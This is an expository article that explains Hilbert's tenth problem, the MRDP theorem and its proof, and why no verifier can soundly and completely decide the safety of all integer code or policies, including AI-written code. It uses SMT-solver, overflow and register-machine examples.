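# Hilbert's tenth problem and the limits of automatically checking AI-written integer code and policies

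## What does it mean to check integer code or a policy automatically?

In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert announced a list of 23 problems to guide the next century of research. The tenth was to find one process that could determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients for which one seeks integer solutions. Integers are the whole numbers, positive, negative and zero, and a polynomial is an expression built from variables and numbers by adding, subtracting and multiplying. An example in Quanta Magazine's *New Proofs Probe the Limits of Mathematical Truth* is x² + y² = 5, which has solutions including x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = −1. The equation x² + y² = 3 has no solution, because the only squares up to 3 are 0 and 1, and no two of these add up to 3. In 1970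 the Russian mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no process can decide this for every Diophantine equation.

This matters for software because programs calculate with integers, and so do many of the rules organisations use to approve payments or grant access. A policy is a set of written rules that permits or denies requests. A verifier is a program that takes code or a policy, together with a requirement, and reports whether the requirement always holds. For example, a program might read two integers x and y and crash if x² + y² = 3. It is safe because that equation has no integer solution. A verifier that could settle every case of this kind would be the process Hilbert asked for.

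Automatic checking has become more pressing as AI systems write more of the code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms and compared early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them late or not at all. Coding agents, which carry out longer tasks semi-autonomously, raised the number of lines of code by 30%. The study found no statistically significant increase in finished tasks, and its estimates rule out a gain above 12%. The obstacle was review, which took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. These findings don't measure arithmetic mistakes in particular, but they suggest that reviewers'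 time is the limiting factor, and a verifier saves some of that time wherever somebody has written down what the code must never do.

### From a rule to a violation condition

Suppose a company asks an AI system to write the rule its purchasing software uses to approve orders. An order consists of u units at a price of p dollars each, both integers. The rule permits an order when u and p are both at least 1 and u·p is at most 1000. The company requires that u + p be at most 1001 for every permitted order. This requirement is artificial, but it is small enough to follow by hand and contains the difficulty that matters.

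To check the rule, a verifier does not start by looking for a reason why the requirement holds. It writes down what a failure would look like:

u ≥ 1 and p ≥ 1 and u·p ≤ 1000 and u + p > 1001

This is the violation condition. The first three parts come from the rule, and the last is the negation of the requirement. A pair of integers that satisfies all four parts is a permitted order that breaks the requirement. If no such pair exists, every permitted order meets the requirement. A constraint is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true, so "safe" means the same as "the violation condition is unsatisfiable". This holds for any rule and any requirement that one can write as formulas.

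A few trials show how close the example comes to failing. An order of 1000 units at 1 dollar is permitted, and its sum is 1001, exactly the limit. At 2 dollars the sum would be 1002, but the product would be 2000, so the order is not permitted. If the company had written 1000 instead of 1001, the order of 1000 units at 1 dollar would have been a violation. With 1001 the requirement holds for all integers, though no number of successful trials can prove this. The product u·p, where one variable multiplies another, is what makes checking such conditions hard in general.

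A policy of this kind is already close to being a formula. A program needs more translation, because its variables change value as it runs. Robert Floyd and C. A. R. Hoare developed the idea of attaching logical statements to programs in the late 1960s, and *Applications of SMT solvers to Program Verification* (Bjørner and de Moura, 2014) describes a modern version. Each assignment creates a new copy of its variable. The instruction x = x + y, which as an equation is true only when y = 0, becomes x₁ = x₀ + y₀, where x₀ is the value before and x₁ the value after. Each branch adds the condition under which the program takes it. The rule is expressed with "assume", which ends a run without an error if its condition is false, and the requirement with "assert", which ends the run in an error if its condition is false. The purchasing rule becomes a three-line program: assume that u and p are at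 least 1, assume that u·p ≤ 1000, assert that u + p ≤ 1001. The violation condition describes the runs that end in the error.

An example from Bjørner and de Moura shows how a solver can improve on ordinary testing. A short routine, like those that read image or video files, steps through a list of numbers in blocks. The first number of each block gives the position of the next block, and the routine skips any entry equal to a certain marker. The routine contains two errors. If the list is empty, it reads an entry that does not exist, which random testing would soon reveal. The other error occurs only when the marker is the last entry before the next block and that block starts at the last entry of the list. For example, given the list 2, 7, 0 and the marker 7, the routine skips one step too far and tries to read a fourth entry. Random inputs may take a long time to hit such a combination.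 A solver treats the combination as a formula, and the values that satisfy the formula are an input that triggers the bug.

Loops make the translation harder. If a loop runs at most three times, a tool can copy its body three times and translate the result. If the number of rounds has no limit, no finite number of copies is enough, and verification tools need an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. Finding invariants is itself a hard problem. The purchasing rule has no loop, so any difficulty in checking it comes from the arithmetic.

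### What counts as an answer

The violation condition usually goes to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas about numbers and other data can be made true. If the solver answers "sat", it also gives values that make the formula true, and these are a concrete violation. "Unsat" means that no such values exist, so the code or policy is safe. "Unknown" means that the solver did not determine whether such values exist.

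De Moura and Bjørner's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2011) explains the usual solver design with a small formula: a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5. The solver first replaces each comparison with a letter, giving "not A, and A or B". It searches over true and false and finds that A false and B true would work. A second component, which handles arithmetic, then rejects this choice because a would have to be below 3 and at least 5. The solver adds this fact to the formula as a new condition, searches again, finds nothing left to try and returns "unsat". Because a formula contains only finitely many comparisons, this process must end if the arithmetic component always returns an answer. For formulas with products of integers, it may not.

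An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a computer can follow without judgement. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm always stops and answers every question in the class correctly; otherwise the class is undecidable. These terms apply to classes rather than single questions, because for any one equation, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, even if nobody can tell which. Hilbert's question was hard because he wanted one process that worked for all equations.

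Semi-decidability is a weaker property. A class is semi-decidable if an algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Whether a polynomial condition on integers is satisfiable is semi-decidable, because one can list all combinations of values in order of size, test each in turn and stop at the first that works. A verifier that searches this way will eventually find a violation if there is one. Confirming safety is harder. On the purchasing rule, a plain search through all pairs of integers would never stop, since there is no violation to find and no point at which the search can safely end.

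A verifier can fail by being unsound or incomplete. A sound verifier never calls an unsafe program safe, and a complete one recognises every safe program as safe. Neither property is useful alone, because a tool that never calls anything safe is sound and a tool that calls everything safe is complete. Soundness usually matters more in security work, because a false alarm wastes somebody's afternoon, while a missed violation may do much more harm. Still, a sound tool that returns "unknown" for most code is not much help.

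### Products of variables

How much an automatic check can achieve depends on the arithmetic in the violation condition. Linear integer arithmetic allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, as in 3u + 2p ≤ 1000. Nonlinear integer arithmetic also allows variables to multiply each other, as in u·p ≤ 1000. Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, a page of the guide to the SMT solver Z3, likewise classes a multiplication as nonlinear when neither side is a constant. Z3 also turns division and remainder into multiplication internally, so a program that divides one variable by another can require nonlinear arithmetic even if it contains no multiplication sign.

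Some solvers always reach a correct answer for linear constraints. According to the Microsoft guide, no procedure for nonlinear integer constraints can be correct and also finish with "sat" or "unsat" on every input, but Z3 still answers many nonlinear problems. The impossibility applies to the class as a whole, so we can still prove the answer for a particular nonlinear case such as the purchasing rule.

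A linear solver can handle a product by treating it as one more unknown. Lean, a programming language in which people write machine-checkable proofs, has a solver that does this. Lean's *Linear Integer Arithmetic* describes the solver as complete for linear constraints and explains that it represents an expression like x * x as a variable. Applied to the purchasing rule, this replaces u·p with a new variable w and leaves the condition u ≥ 1, p ≥ 1, w ≤ 1000 and u + p > 1001. That condition is satisfiable, for instance by u = 1000, p = 2 and w = 5. These values describe no real order, since 1000 times 2 is not 5, but the linear version doesn't exclude them. So linear reasoning alone cannot show that the rule is safe, even though it is. The substitution is still sound, because every real violation would also satisfy the looser condition, but it loses completeness.

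### Which integers the code uses

A violation condition has a definite meaning only once we specify which kind of integer it uses. Mathematical integers have no largest member, and Python's integers can likewise grow as long as the computer has memory to hold them. In Java, C# and C, the ordinary integer type has a fixed width. At 32 bits it runs from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, a little over two billion in either direction, and a result outside this range overflows. In Java, the result wraps around to the other end of the range. Z3's basic arithmetic uses mathematical integers, and the Microsoft guide warns users not to confuse them with machine integers.

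Confusing mathematical integers with machine integers can hide errors. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* gives the example of binary search, a standard method for finding an entry in a sorted list, which repeatedly adds two positions and halves the sum to find the middle. If both positions are 2³⁰, the sum is 2³¹, one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold, and the machine treats it as −2³¹. The program then looks for a list entry at a negative position. A verifier that reasons about mathematical integers will miss this error, but one that models machine arithmetic will find it. A Microsoft tool that used Z3 to model machine arithmetic discovered several overflow bugs in the company's code.

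The purchasing rule fails in the same way. Suppose the company's software is in Java and stores u, p and their product as 32-bit integers. An order of 65,536 units at 65,536 dollars each costs 4,294,967,296 dollars, which is 2³². The machine keeps only the last 32 binary digits of the product, all of which are zero. Since 0 is at most 1000, the rule permits this order, for which u + p is 131,072. The same rule is safe in Python.

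However, fixed width helps the verifier because the variables can take only finitely many values, so an algorithm can in principle settle every requirement on them. Two 32-bit variables, for example, have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of values, which is far too many to try one at a time in practice. Hilbert's question, and the negative answer to it, concern integers of unlimited size.

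## Why can no algorithm decide every polynomial equation in integers?

The negative answer to Hilbert's question follows from a theorem about sets of numbers. Davis (1973), in *Hilbert's Tenth Problem is Unsolvable*, starts with a set of numbers and looks for an equation that defines it, whereas mathematicians normally start with an equation and look for its solutions. Matiyasevich, Robinson, Davis and Putnam proved that the sets with such an equation are exactly those that a computer program can list, a result known as the MRDP theorem.

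### Sets defined by equations

The equation n = (x + 2)(y + 2), where n, x and y are natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …), has the solution x = 1, y = 3 when n = 15. It has no solution when n = 7, because both factors are at least 2 and 7 is prime. The equation is solvable exactly when n is composite, meaning a product of two numbers greater than 1. Here n is a parameter, which we fix before solving for the unknowns x and y. A set of natural numbers is Diophantine if there is a polynomial P with integer coefficients such that n belongs to the set exactly when P(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ.

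The same definition works for relations between several parameters. For example, a ≤ b holds when a + x = b is solvable, and a divides b when ax = b is solvable. Some sets are easy to define while their complements are not. The equation n = x(2y + 3) defines the positive numbers that are not powers of 2, because these are the ones with an odd factor of at least 3. Nobody knew for a long time whether any equation defines the powers of 2 themselves.

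Two tricks combine polynomial equations into one. If A and B are polynomials, "A = 0 or B = 0" means the same as AB = 0. "A = 0 and B = 0" means the same as A² + B² = 0, because squares are never negative and so add up to zero only if both are zero. *The MRDP Theorem* (Smith, 2024) uses the first trick to define the multiples of 2 or 3 by the equation (n − 2x)(n − 3y) = 0. The equation (n − 2x)² + (n − 3y)² = 0 defines the multiples of both. The two conditions need different unknowns, since the x that works for one may not work for the other. In a longer example from *Undecidability in number theory* (Koenigsmann, 2013), a positive c is the greatest common divisor of a and b exactly when cu = a, cv = b and c = ax + by can be solved together in integers.

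There is no similar trick for "not". An equation has no solution when every one of infinitely many combinations of values fails to satisfy it, and there is no obvious way to express that in a single equation. Davis proves that some of these negative statements define sets that are not Diophantine.

With these tricks we can turn the purchasing rule from the previous section into one equation. Its violation condition was u ≥ 1, p ≥ 1, u·p ≤ 1000 and u + p > 1001. Each inequality becomes an equation with one more unknown for the gap between the two sides, which gives u = 1 + a, p = 1 + b, u·p + c = 1000 and u + p = 1002 + d. Together they say:

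(u − 1 − a)² + (p − 1 − b)² + (u·p + c − 1000)² + (u + p − 1002 − d)² = 0

The rule is safe because this equation has no solution in natural numbers. A verifier that checks the rule is therefore solving a problem of the kind Hilbert posed.

Hilbert asked about solutions in integers, but an algorithm for integers would give one for natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), and vice versa. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770 that every natural number is a sum of four integer squares, as 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. If we replace each unknown x by r² + s² + t² + w², the new equation therefore has a solution in integers exactly when the old one has a solution in natural numbers. To convert from integers to natural numbers, Jones and Matijasevic (1991), in *Proof of Recursive Unsolvability of Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, multiply together all versions of the polynomial with changed signs. With two unknowns the product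 is P(x, y)·P(−x, y)·P(x, −y)·P(−x, −y), which is zero for some natural numbers exactly when P is zero for some integers. From here on, the unknowns are natural numbers.

### Listable sets

A set is listable, or recursively enumerable, if a program can print exactly its members, in any order and possibly with repeats, so that every member eventually appears. The program may run forever. A set is decidable if a program can correctly answer "does n belong to the set?" for every n. If both a set and its complement are listable, the set is decidable, because a program can run both listings side by side until n appears in one of them. If only the set itself is listable, waiting cannot show that a number is outside it, since the number may still appear later.

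Every Diophantine set is listable, because a program can go through all combinations of values for n and the unknowns and print n whenever the polynomial equals zero. The same search makes the satisfiability of polynomial conditions semi-decidable.

The hard part of the MRDP theorem is the converse, that every listable set is Diophantine. One surprising consequence is that some polynomial equation defines the primes, since a program can list them. Smith prints one, a sum of fourteen squares that takes up several lines. Putnam observed that if P(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 defines a set of positive numbers, then the positive values of the polynomial n(1 − P²) are exactly the members of that set. The value is n when P is zero, and otherwise it is zero or negative because P² is at least 1. There is therefore a polynomial whose positive values are exactly the primes.

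Martin Davis conjectured the converse while he was a graduate student at Princeton. He had studied under the logician Emil Post, who wrote in 1944 that Hilbert's tenth problem "begs for an unsolvability proof" (Larchey-Wendling and Forster, 2020, *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq (Extended Version)*). According to Calvert, Harizanov and colleagues (2024), in *In memory of Martin Davis*, Davis wrote down the first steps in 1950, and mathematicians later called the conjecture his "daring hypothesis".

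Davis started from a method that Kurt Gödel had used in 1931 to encode a sequence of numbers as just two numbers. For example, 1522 and 6 encode the sequence 3, 1, 2, because 1522 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 1 + 6, remainder 1 when divided by 1 + 2·6, and remainder 2 when divided by 1 + 3·6. By the Chinese remainder theorem, such a pair exists for every finite sequence. Since a program's run is a sequence of states, one can say that a run exists by saying that there are two numbers encoding a sequence in which every state follows correctly from the one before.

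Davis proved that each listable set has a definition in what is now called the Davis normal form: n belongs to the set exactly when there is a z such that, for every y up to z, the equation P(n, z, y, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution in x₁ to xₖ. Without the phrase "for every y up to z", this would be a Diophantine definition, but it took another twenty years to remove that phrase.

### Programs as equations with exponents

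Davis and Hilary Putnam found a way to remove it in the late 1950s, but their equations could have unknowns in the exponents, as in 2ˣ + y = zʸ, and their proof relied on a then unproved assumption about long, evenly spaced runs of primes. Julia Robinson showed how to do without the assumption and simplified the argument. In 1961 the three published a proof that every listable set can be defined by an equation of this kind, called an exponential Diophantine equation.

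Jones and Matijasevic give a later, more direct proof of this, which encodes the run of a program as the digits of a few large numbers. Their programs run on a register machine, a simple model of a computer. It has a fixed number of registers, each holding a natural number of any size, and a program of numbered lines. A line can add 1 to a register, subtract 1 from it, jump to another line, or jump only if a register is zero. These instructions are enough to compute anything an ordinary computer can, though far more slowly.

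Consider a machine with one register R and four lines:

1. If R = 0, go to line 4.
2. Subtract 1 from R.
3. Go to line 1.
4. Stop.

If the machine starts with 2 in register R, it counts down to 0 and reaches line 4 after seven steps. The table records the run, with time going from right to left. The first row shows the content of R at each step. Each of the other rows stands for one line of the program and has a 1 at every step where the machine is at that line.

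| Step | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| L₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L₄ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now read each row as an ordinary number, so that R = 11,122 and L₂ = 10,010. Multiplying a number by 10 moves its digits one place to the left, which here means one step later. The content of the register at any step is its content one step earlier, less 1 if the machine was at line 2, and at step 0 it is 2. A single equation says this for all steps at once:

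R = 10·R + 2 − 10·L₂

The numbers satisfy the equation, since 111,220 + 2 − 100,100 = 11,122. The equation replaces the phrase "for every step", because ordinary addition acts on all the digits of a number together.

The jumps need one more relation. Line 3 always leads to line 1, so wherever 10·L₃ has a 1, L₁ must also have a 1. Jones and Matijasevic call this relation masking. A number r is masked by s if no binary digit of r is larger than the digit of s in the same place. Line 1 leads to line 2 or line 4, so L₂ + L₄ must mask 10·L₁. A second masking condition determines which of the two comes next. It subtracts 2R from a shifted row of 1s, and the subtraction has to borrow the 1 at each place where R was positive one step before. Other conditions require that the machine starts at line 1, is at exactly one line at a time, and ends at line 4.

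The actual proof uses a power of 2 as the base instead of 10, large enough that each register's content fits in one digit. For this run, 32 is enough. The base and the number of steps are also unknowns, so the conditions have a solution exactly when the machine eventually stops.

We still have to express masking by equations. A theorem that Édouard Lucas proved in 1878 implies that s masks r exactly when the binomial coefficient "s choose r", the number of ways to pick r things out of s, is odd. In binary, 6 is 110 and 4 is 100, so 6 masks 4, and the number of ways to pick 4 things out of 6 is 15, which is odd. 6 does not mask 1, and the number of ways to pick 1 thing out of 6 is 6, which is even. Binomial coefficients appear as digits of powers. For example, 101⁴ = 104,060,401, and reading this in blocks of two digits from the right gives 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, the numbers of ways to pick 0, 1,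 2, 3 or 4 things out of 4. Every condition on the run can therefore be written as an equation with powers in it, and adding up squares combines these equations into one.

The method works for any register machine. The example in Jones and Matijasevic computes Fibonacci numbers with five registers and nineteen lines, and takes 23 steps when started with 2. The method also covers any listable set, since we can write a machine that starts with n in a register, goes through the list and stops if it finds n. The resulting equation, with n as its parameter, is solvable exactly when n is in the set.

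### Removing the exponents

After 1961 one gap was left. If some ordinary Diophantine equation could express the relation a = bᶜ, it could replace every power in the equations of Davis, Putnam and Robinson. Robinson had been working on this since the beginning of the 1950s, as Matiyasevich (1992), in *My collaboration with Julia Robinson*, recounts. Her teacher Alfred Tarski suspected that not even the powers of 2 were Diophantine. Robinson proved that one does not need to start with powers. It is enough to find any Diophantine relation J(a, b) with two properties:

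- whenever J(a, b) holds, a is less than bᵇ;
- for every k, there are a and b for which J(a, b) holds and a is greater than bᵏ.

Roughly, a must grow faster than every fixed power of b, but not too much faster. Robinson called this a relation of exponential growth.

Many people doubted that one existed. The logician Georg Kreisel, reviewing the 1961 paper, thought it likely that the result was "not closely connected with Hilbert's tenth problem". He reasoned that if every listable set were Diophantine, then every Diophantine equation could be reduced to one with a fixed number of unknowns and a fixed degree. He reasonably found that implausible, but it turned out to be true.

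Yuri Matiyasevich began working on the problem as a student in Leningrad in 1965. His adviser told him he need not read the American papers, because the Americans had not succeeded. He eventually read them, spent years looking for a relation of exponential growth, and gave up in 1969. When Robinson published a new paper that autumn, he decided not to read it, but a Soviet reviewing journal asked him to review it. The paper compared how often two sequences of remainders repeat, which he calls "a fresh and wonderful idea". On 3 January 1970 he thought he had the equation. He found a mistake by the end of the day and fixed it the next morning.

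Matiyasevich used the Fibonacci numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. They grow exponentially, and a polynomial equation can identify them. The equation x² − xy − y² = ±1 holds for neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, such as x = 13 and y = 8, and for no other pairs of natural numbers. But a relation of exponential growth also has to connect a Fibonacci number to its position in the sequence, which this equation doesn't include. Matiyasevich made that connection using divisibility. If the square of the nth Fibonacci number divides the mth, then the nth Fibonacci number also divides m. For example, the fourth Fibonacci number is 3, the first positive one divisible by 9 is the twelfth, 144, and 3 divides 12. The condition on squares is easy to write as an equation, and it gives information about the position m. The property isn't hard to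 prove, but Matiyasevich believes nobody had noticed it before 1969. He derived it from a theorem by Nikolai Vorob'ev that had just appeared in the third edition of a popular book, and he wonders whether the problem would have been solved ten years earlier if the first edition had included the theorem.

Later proofs replace the Fibonacci numbers with the solutions of x² − (a² − 1)y² = 1, a form of Pell's equation. For a = 10, the first solutions (x, y) are (1, 0), (10, 1), (199, 20), (3970, 399) and (79201, 7960). After the first two, each pair is 2a (here 20) times the previous pair, minus the pair before that. Two facts about remainders make these numbers useful.

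The first fact is that dividing the y-values by a − 1 leaves remainders that count up from zero. For example, dividing 0, 1, 20, 399 and 7960 by 9 leaves 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second, which Robinson discovered, connects the solutions to powers. If (x, y) is the solution in position n, counting from 0, then x − (a − k)y leaves the same remainder as kⁿ when divided by 2ak − k² − 1. With a = 10 and k = 2, the values of x − 8y are 1, 2, 39, 778 and 15,521, and dividing them by 35 leaves 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The remainders stop matching the powers of 2 once the powers exceed 35, but a larger a raises this limit as high as necessary.

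So polynomial equations can express kⁿ if they can express that y is in position n. The remainders that count up don't determine the position alone, because they start again at zero after a − 1 positions. Jones and Matijasevic solve this problem with three Pell equations. Suppose we want to express that C is the y-value in position B of the sequence for some number A.

1. The first Pell equation says that C is in some position p of that sequence. We need to force p = B.
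2. The second also uses A. Its y-value must be a positive multiple of 2C², and by a divisibility property like the one for Fibonacci numbers, its position is then a multiple of C.
3. The third uses a different number G in place of A and has a y-value H in some position r. G must leave the remainder 1 when divided by 2C, so H and r leave the same remainder on division by 2C. Requiring H and B to do so as well ties r to B.
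4. G must also leave the same remainder as A when divided by the x-value of the second equation. If H and C agree in this respect too, then r equals p or −p, up to multiples of 2C.

Together these conditions make B equal to p or −p, up to a multiple of 2C. Neither B nor p is larger than C, so they must be equal. All the conditions are equations or statements about remainders, both of which are Diophantine. Davis describes the proof that exponentiation is Diophantine as the hardest part of the argument. This proof completes the MRDP theorem. Mathematicians have since extended the undecidability result beyond the integers. Koymans and Pagano (2026), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, describe their proof that it holds in every infinite number system generated from finitely many elements by addition and multiplication.

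### From halting to Hilbert's problem

Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. If we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define K as the set of numbers n for which program n stops when its input is n.

K is listable. A program can list it by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, giving each program its own number as input and printing that number if the program stops. But K is not decidable. Suppose a program could decide it. We could then write another program that uses it to check whether an input n is in K, then runs forever if n is in K and stops if it isn't. This new program has a number m. It stops on input m exactly when m is not in K, which means when it does not stop on input m, a contradiction.

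By the MRDP theorem, there is a polynomial P such that P(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 is solvable exactly when n is in K. An algorithm that decided the solvability of every Diophantine equation could decide this one for each n, and so would decide K. Since K is undecidable, no such algorithm exists. The argument needs only this one family of equations, which differ only in the value of n.

The proof is about Turing machines and register machines. To conclude that no method could do what Hilbert wanted, we also need the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that these machines can carry out every mechanical procedure. The thesis cannot be proved because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion, but Jones and Matijasevic point out that all known definitions of an algorithm have turned out to be equivalent.

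A proof may still settle a particular equation, such as the purchasing rule's, but Davis proved that related general questions are also undecidable. No algorithm can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has exactly one solution, finitely many, or an even number.

For any consistent system of axioms that is strong enough to carry out ordinary arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list, some equation has no solution but the system cannot prove that it has none. If the system could prove this for every equation without a solution, a program could decide any equation by searching for a solution and, at the same time, searching the list of theorems for a proof that there is none. One of the two searches would always end, so the program would be the algorithm that cannot exist. Smith uses this argument to derive Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem from the MRDP theorem. A verifier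 may therefore be unable to prove from its axioms that a safe program is safe, however long it searches.

### Machine-checked proofs

The proof has many small arithmetical steps where a mistake could go unnoticed, and several groups have checked it with proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if each step follows from stated rules. Larchey-Wendling and Forster produced the first complete version, in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. They translate the halting problem for Turing machines in stages into the solvability of Diophantine equations. One stage uses FRACTRAN, a small programming language by John Conway in which a program is a list of fractions. The program repeatedly multiplies a whole number by the first fraction that gives another whole number. These steps are close to polynomial arithmetic, so the translation into equations is easier to follow than the one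 from register machines. The work added about 8,000 lines to an existing library of undecidable problems, 3,000 of them for Matiyasevich's results, and another 4,000 to shared code. It covers both natural numbers and integers, and includes the easy direction, that programs can recognise every Diophantine relation.

In this version, Larchey-Wendling and Forster count a problem as undecidable if a computable function translates the halting problem, or another problem already known to be undecidable, into it. They rely on the fact that every function definable in Coq without extra axioms is computable, so they do not program each translation as a Turing machine.

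The version in Isabelle, another proof assistant, started as a student project. *Beginners' Quest to Formalize Mathematics* (Bayer, David and colleagues, 2019) describes how Matiyasevich, who had never used a proof assistant, recruited undergraduates in Bremen in 2017. One team worked on exponentiation and the other on register machines. The number theory went fairly smoothly, because the written proofs were detailed and automatic tools could fill in many steps. The register machines were harder. The textbook proof treats one central property as an obvious extension of a special case, but the students were stuck on it for months, until one of them wrote out every intermediate step on paper.

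Bayer and David (2025), in *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations*, report that the Isabelle proof is complete and compare it with the others. Karol Pąk has also formalised the full theorem, in the proof assistant Mizar, but he takes the Davis normal form as the definition of a listable set. His proof therefore omits Davis's early work, the step from actual programs to that form. In Lean, Mario Carneiro has formalised the last part of the theorem to be proved historically, that exponentiation is Diophantine. Bayer and David added a checked proof in Isabelle that every Diophantine equation can be reduced to one with eleven integer unknowns. They found that published proofs in this area often left out too much to formalise, and sometimes too much to understand, so they wrote out the missing arguments.

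## What exactly can no verifier of programs or policies do?

One line of code is enough to turn a Diophantine equation into a program that needs checking. Take a polynomial D with integer coefficients and unknowns x₁ to xₖ, and write a function that takes the unknowns as inputs and asserts that D is not zero. For the equation x² + y² = 3, the function looks like this in Python, where integers can grow without limit:

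```
def check(x, y):
    assert x*x + y*y - 3 != 0
```

An input makes the assertion fail exactly when it solves the equation, so the function is safe exactly when the equation has no integer solution. A short script can write such a function for any polynomial. If a verifier always stopped and correctly reported whether these functions are safe, we could run the script and then the verifier to decide whether any given Diophantine equation has an integer solution. The MRDP theorem rules this out, so no such verifier exists.

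The same argument works for policies. Consider a policy that permits a request if D(x₁, …, xₖ) = 0, where the x's are numbers in the request, and denies it otherwise. It denies every request exactly when the equation has no solution, so no algorithm can determine whether a policy ever permits anything for all policies of this kind. Other common questions about policies are undecidable for the same reason. If an algorithm could tell whether two policies always agree, we could find out whether the equation has a solution by comparing this policy with one that denies everything. If an algorithm could tell whether a new rule changes any decision, we could find out by adding the rule "permit if D = 0" to a policy that denies everything.

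Neither the function nor the policy contains a loop or calls itself. The halting problem is to decide whether a program ever stops on a given input, but the function above always stops after a few multiplications and additions, and anyone can check a single input by running it. Verification is difficult here because it has to cover infinitely many inputs. Verifying integer code therefore remains undecidable even without loops, as long as the code can multiply variables of unlimited size.

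No verifier can correctly decide the safety of every function, even in a family of functions that differ in only one number. The previous section described a polynomial P for which P(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 is solvable exactly when program n stops on input n. We get such a family by writing one function that asserts P(n, x₁, …, xₖ) ≠ 0 and changing only the constant n.

### Zero somewhere and zero everywhere

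No algorithm can always tell whether a polynomial is zero for some integer inputs, but it is fairly easy to tell whether it is zero for all of them. Suppose one function returns (x + y)(x − y) and another returns x² − y². To find out whether they always agree, we multiply out the brackets and compare the coefficients. If the coefficients are the same, the functions agree on all integers. Otherwise, they differ for some input.

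In 1983 Ibarra and Moran, in *Probabilistic Algorithms for Deciding Equivalence of Straight-Line Programs*, studied this question for straight-line programs, which only add, subtract and multiply, without branches or loops. Multiplying out the expressions always gives the right answer, but it can take exponentially long. A program that computes x + y and then squares the result 30 times has 31 instructions, but its expanded form has more than a billion terms.

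Their faster method subtracts one program's result from the other's and tests at random inputs whether the difference is always zero. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero at only a small share of the points in a large enough range. If the program has r instructions and t inputs, and we pick each input at random between 1 and 2t·2ʳ, such a polynomial is nonzero at least half the time. Its values can have exponentially many digits, so the method calculates only their remainders on division by a random number m. A nonzero remainder proves that the programs differ, but the method misses a difference when its value is a multiple of m. With 8(r + t) rounds, each with new inputs and a new m, the chance of missing a difference is below one half, and repeating the whole procedure makes it as small as we like.

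Random inputs don't help in the same way with an assertion that D is never zero. They can detect that a polynomial isn't identically zero because such a polynomial is nonzero almost everywhere. But this assertion fails only where D is zero, and there may be only one such point among infinitely many.

Comparing programs becomes undecidable once they can branch on whether D is zero. A function that returns 1 if D = 0, and 0 otherwise, is equivalent to a function that always returns 0 exactly when D = 0 has no solution. Division that rounds down has the same effect without a branch, since 1 divided by 1 + D² rounds down to 1 when D is zero and to 0 otherwise. *Straight-Line Programs with One Input Variable* (Ibarra and Leininger, 1982) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a straight-line program with this kind of division always outputs 0, even if the program has only two inputs.

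With one input, the question is decidable. Ibarra and Leininger showed that two such programs are equivalent if they agree on every input of size at most 2 to the power 2^(λr²), where r is the length of the longer program and λ is a fixed constant. This is useless as a practical test, because if λ were 1, two programs of three instructions each would need more than 2⁵¹² trials. It also follows that no program of this kind can turn each natural number into a different pair of natural numbers and produce every pair. If one could, a single input could encode two, and the question with one input would be undecidable as well.

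### A safe function that the verifier misses

For any sound verifier V, we can construct a safe function that V does not recognise as safe. Let fₙ be the function that asserts P(n, x₁, …, xₖ) ≠ 0, where P is the integer version of the polynomial above. Then fₙ is safe exactly when program n does not stop on input n.

We can now write a program that takes a number n, constructs fₙ and runs V on it. The program stops if V outputs "safe" and runs forever otherwise. This program also has a number, m. If V output "safe" for fₘ, program m would stop on input m, so fₘ would be unsafe, which contradicts the soundness of V. V therefore does not output "safe" for fₘ. This means that program m runs forever on input m, so fₘ is safe.

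Anyone with the source code of V can compute m and write down fₘ. Poonen (2012) notes in *Undecidable problems* that, similarly, one can in principle compute a specific question that a given system of axioms leaves open.

The argument never assumes that V stops, so even a verifier that may run forever on some inputs misses fₘ. Giving up termination therefore cannot make a verifier both sound and complete for the safety of integer code. This matters because people often describe the limit as a conflict between several good properties, any one of which a designer could give up. For example, *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* states that no method can be sound, automatic, complete and terminating at once unless the program's memory is finite.

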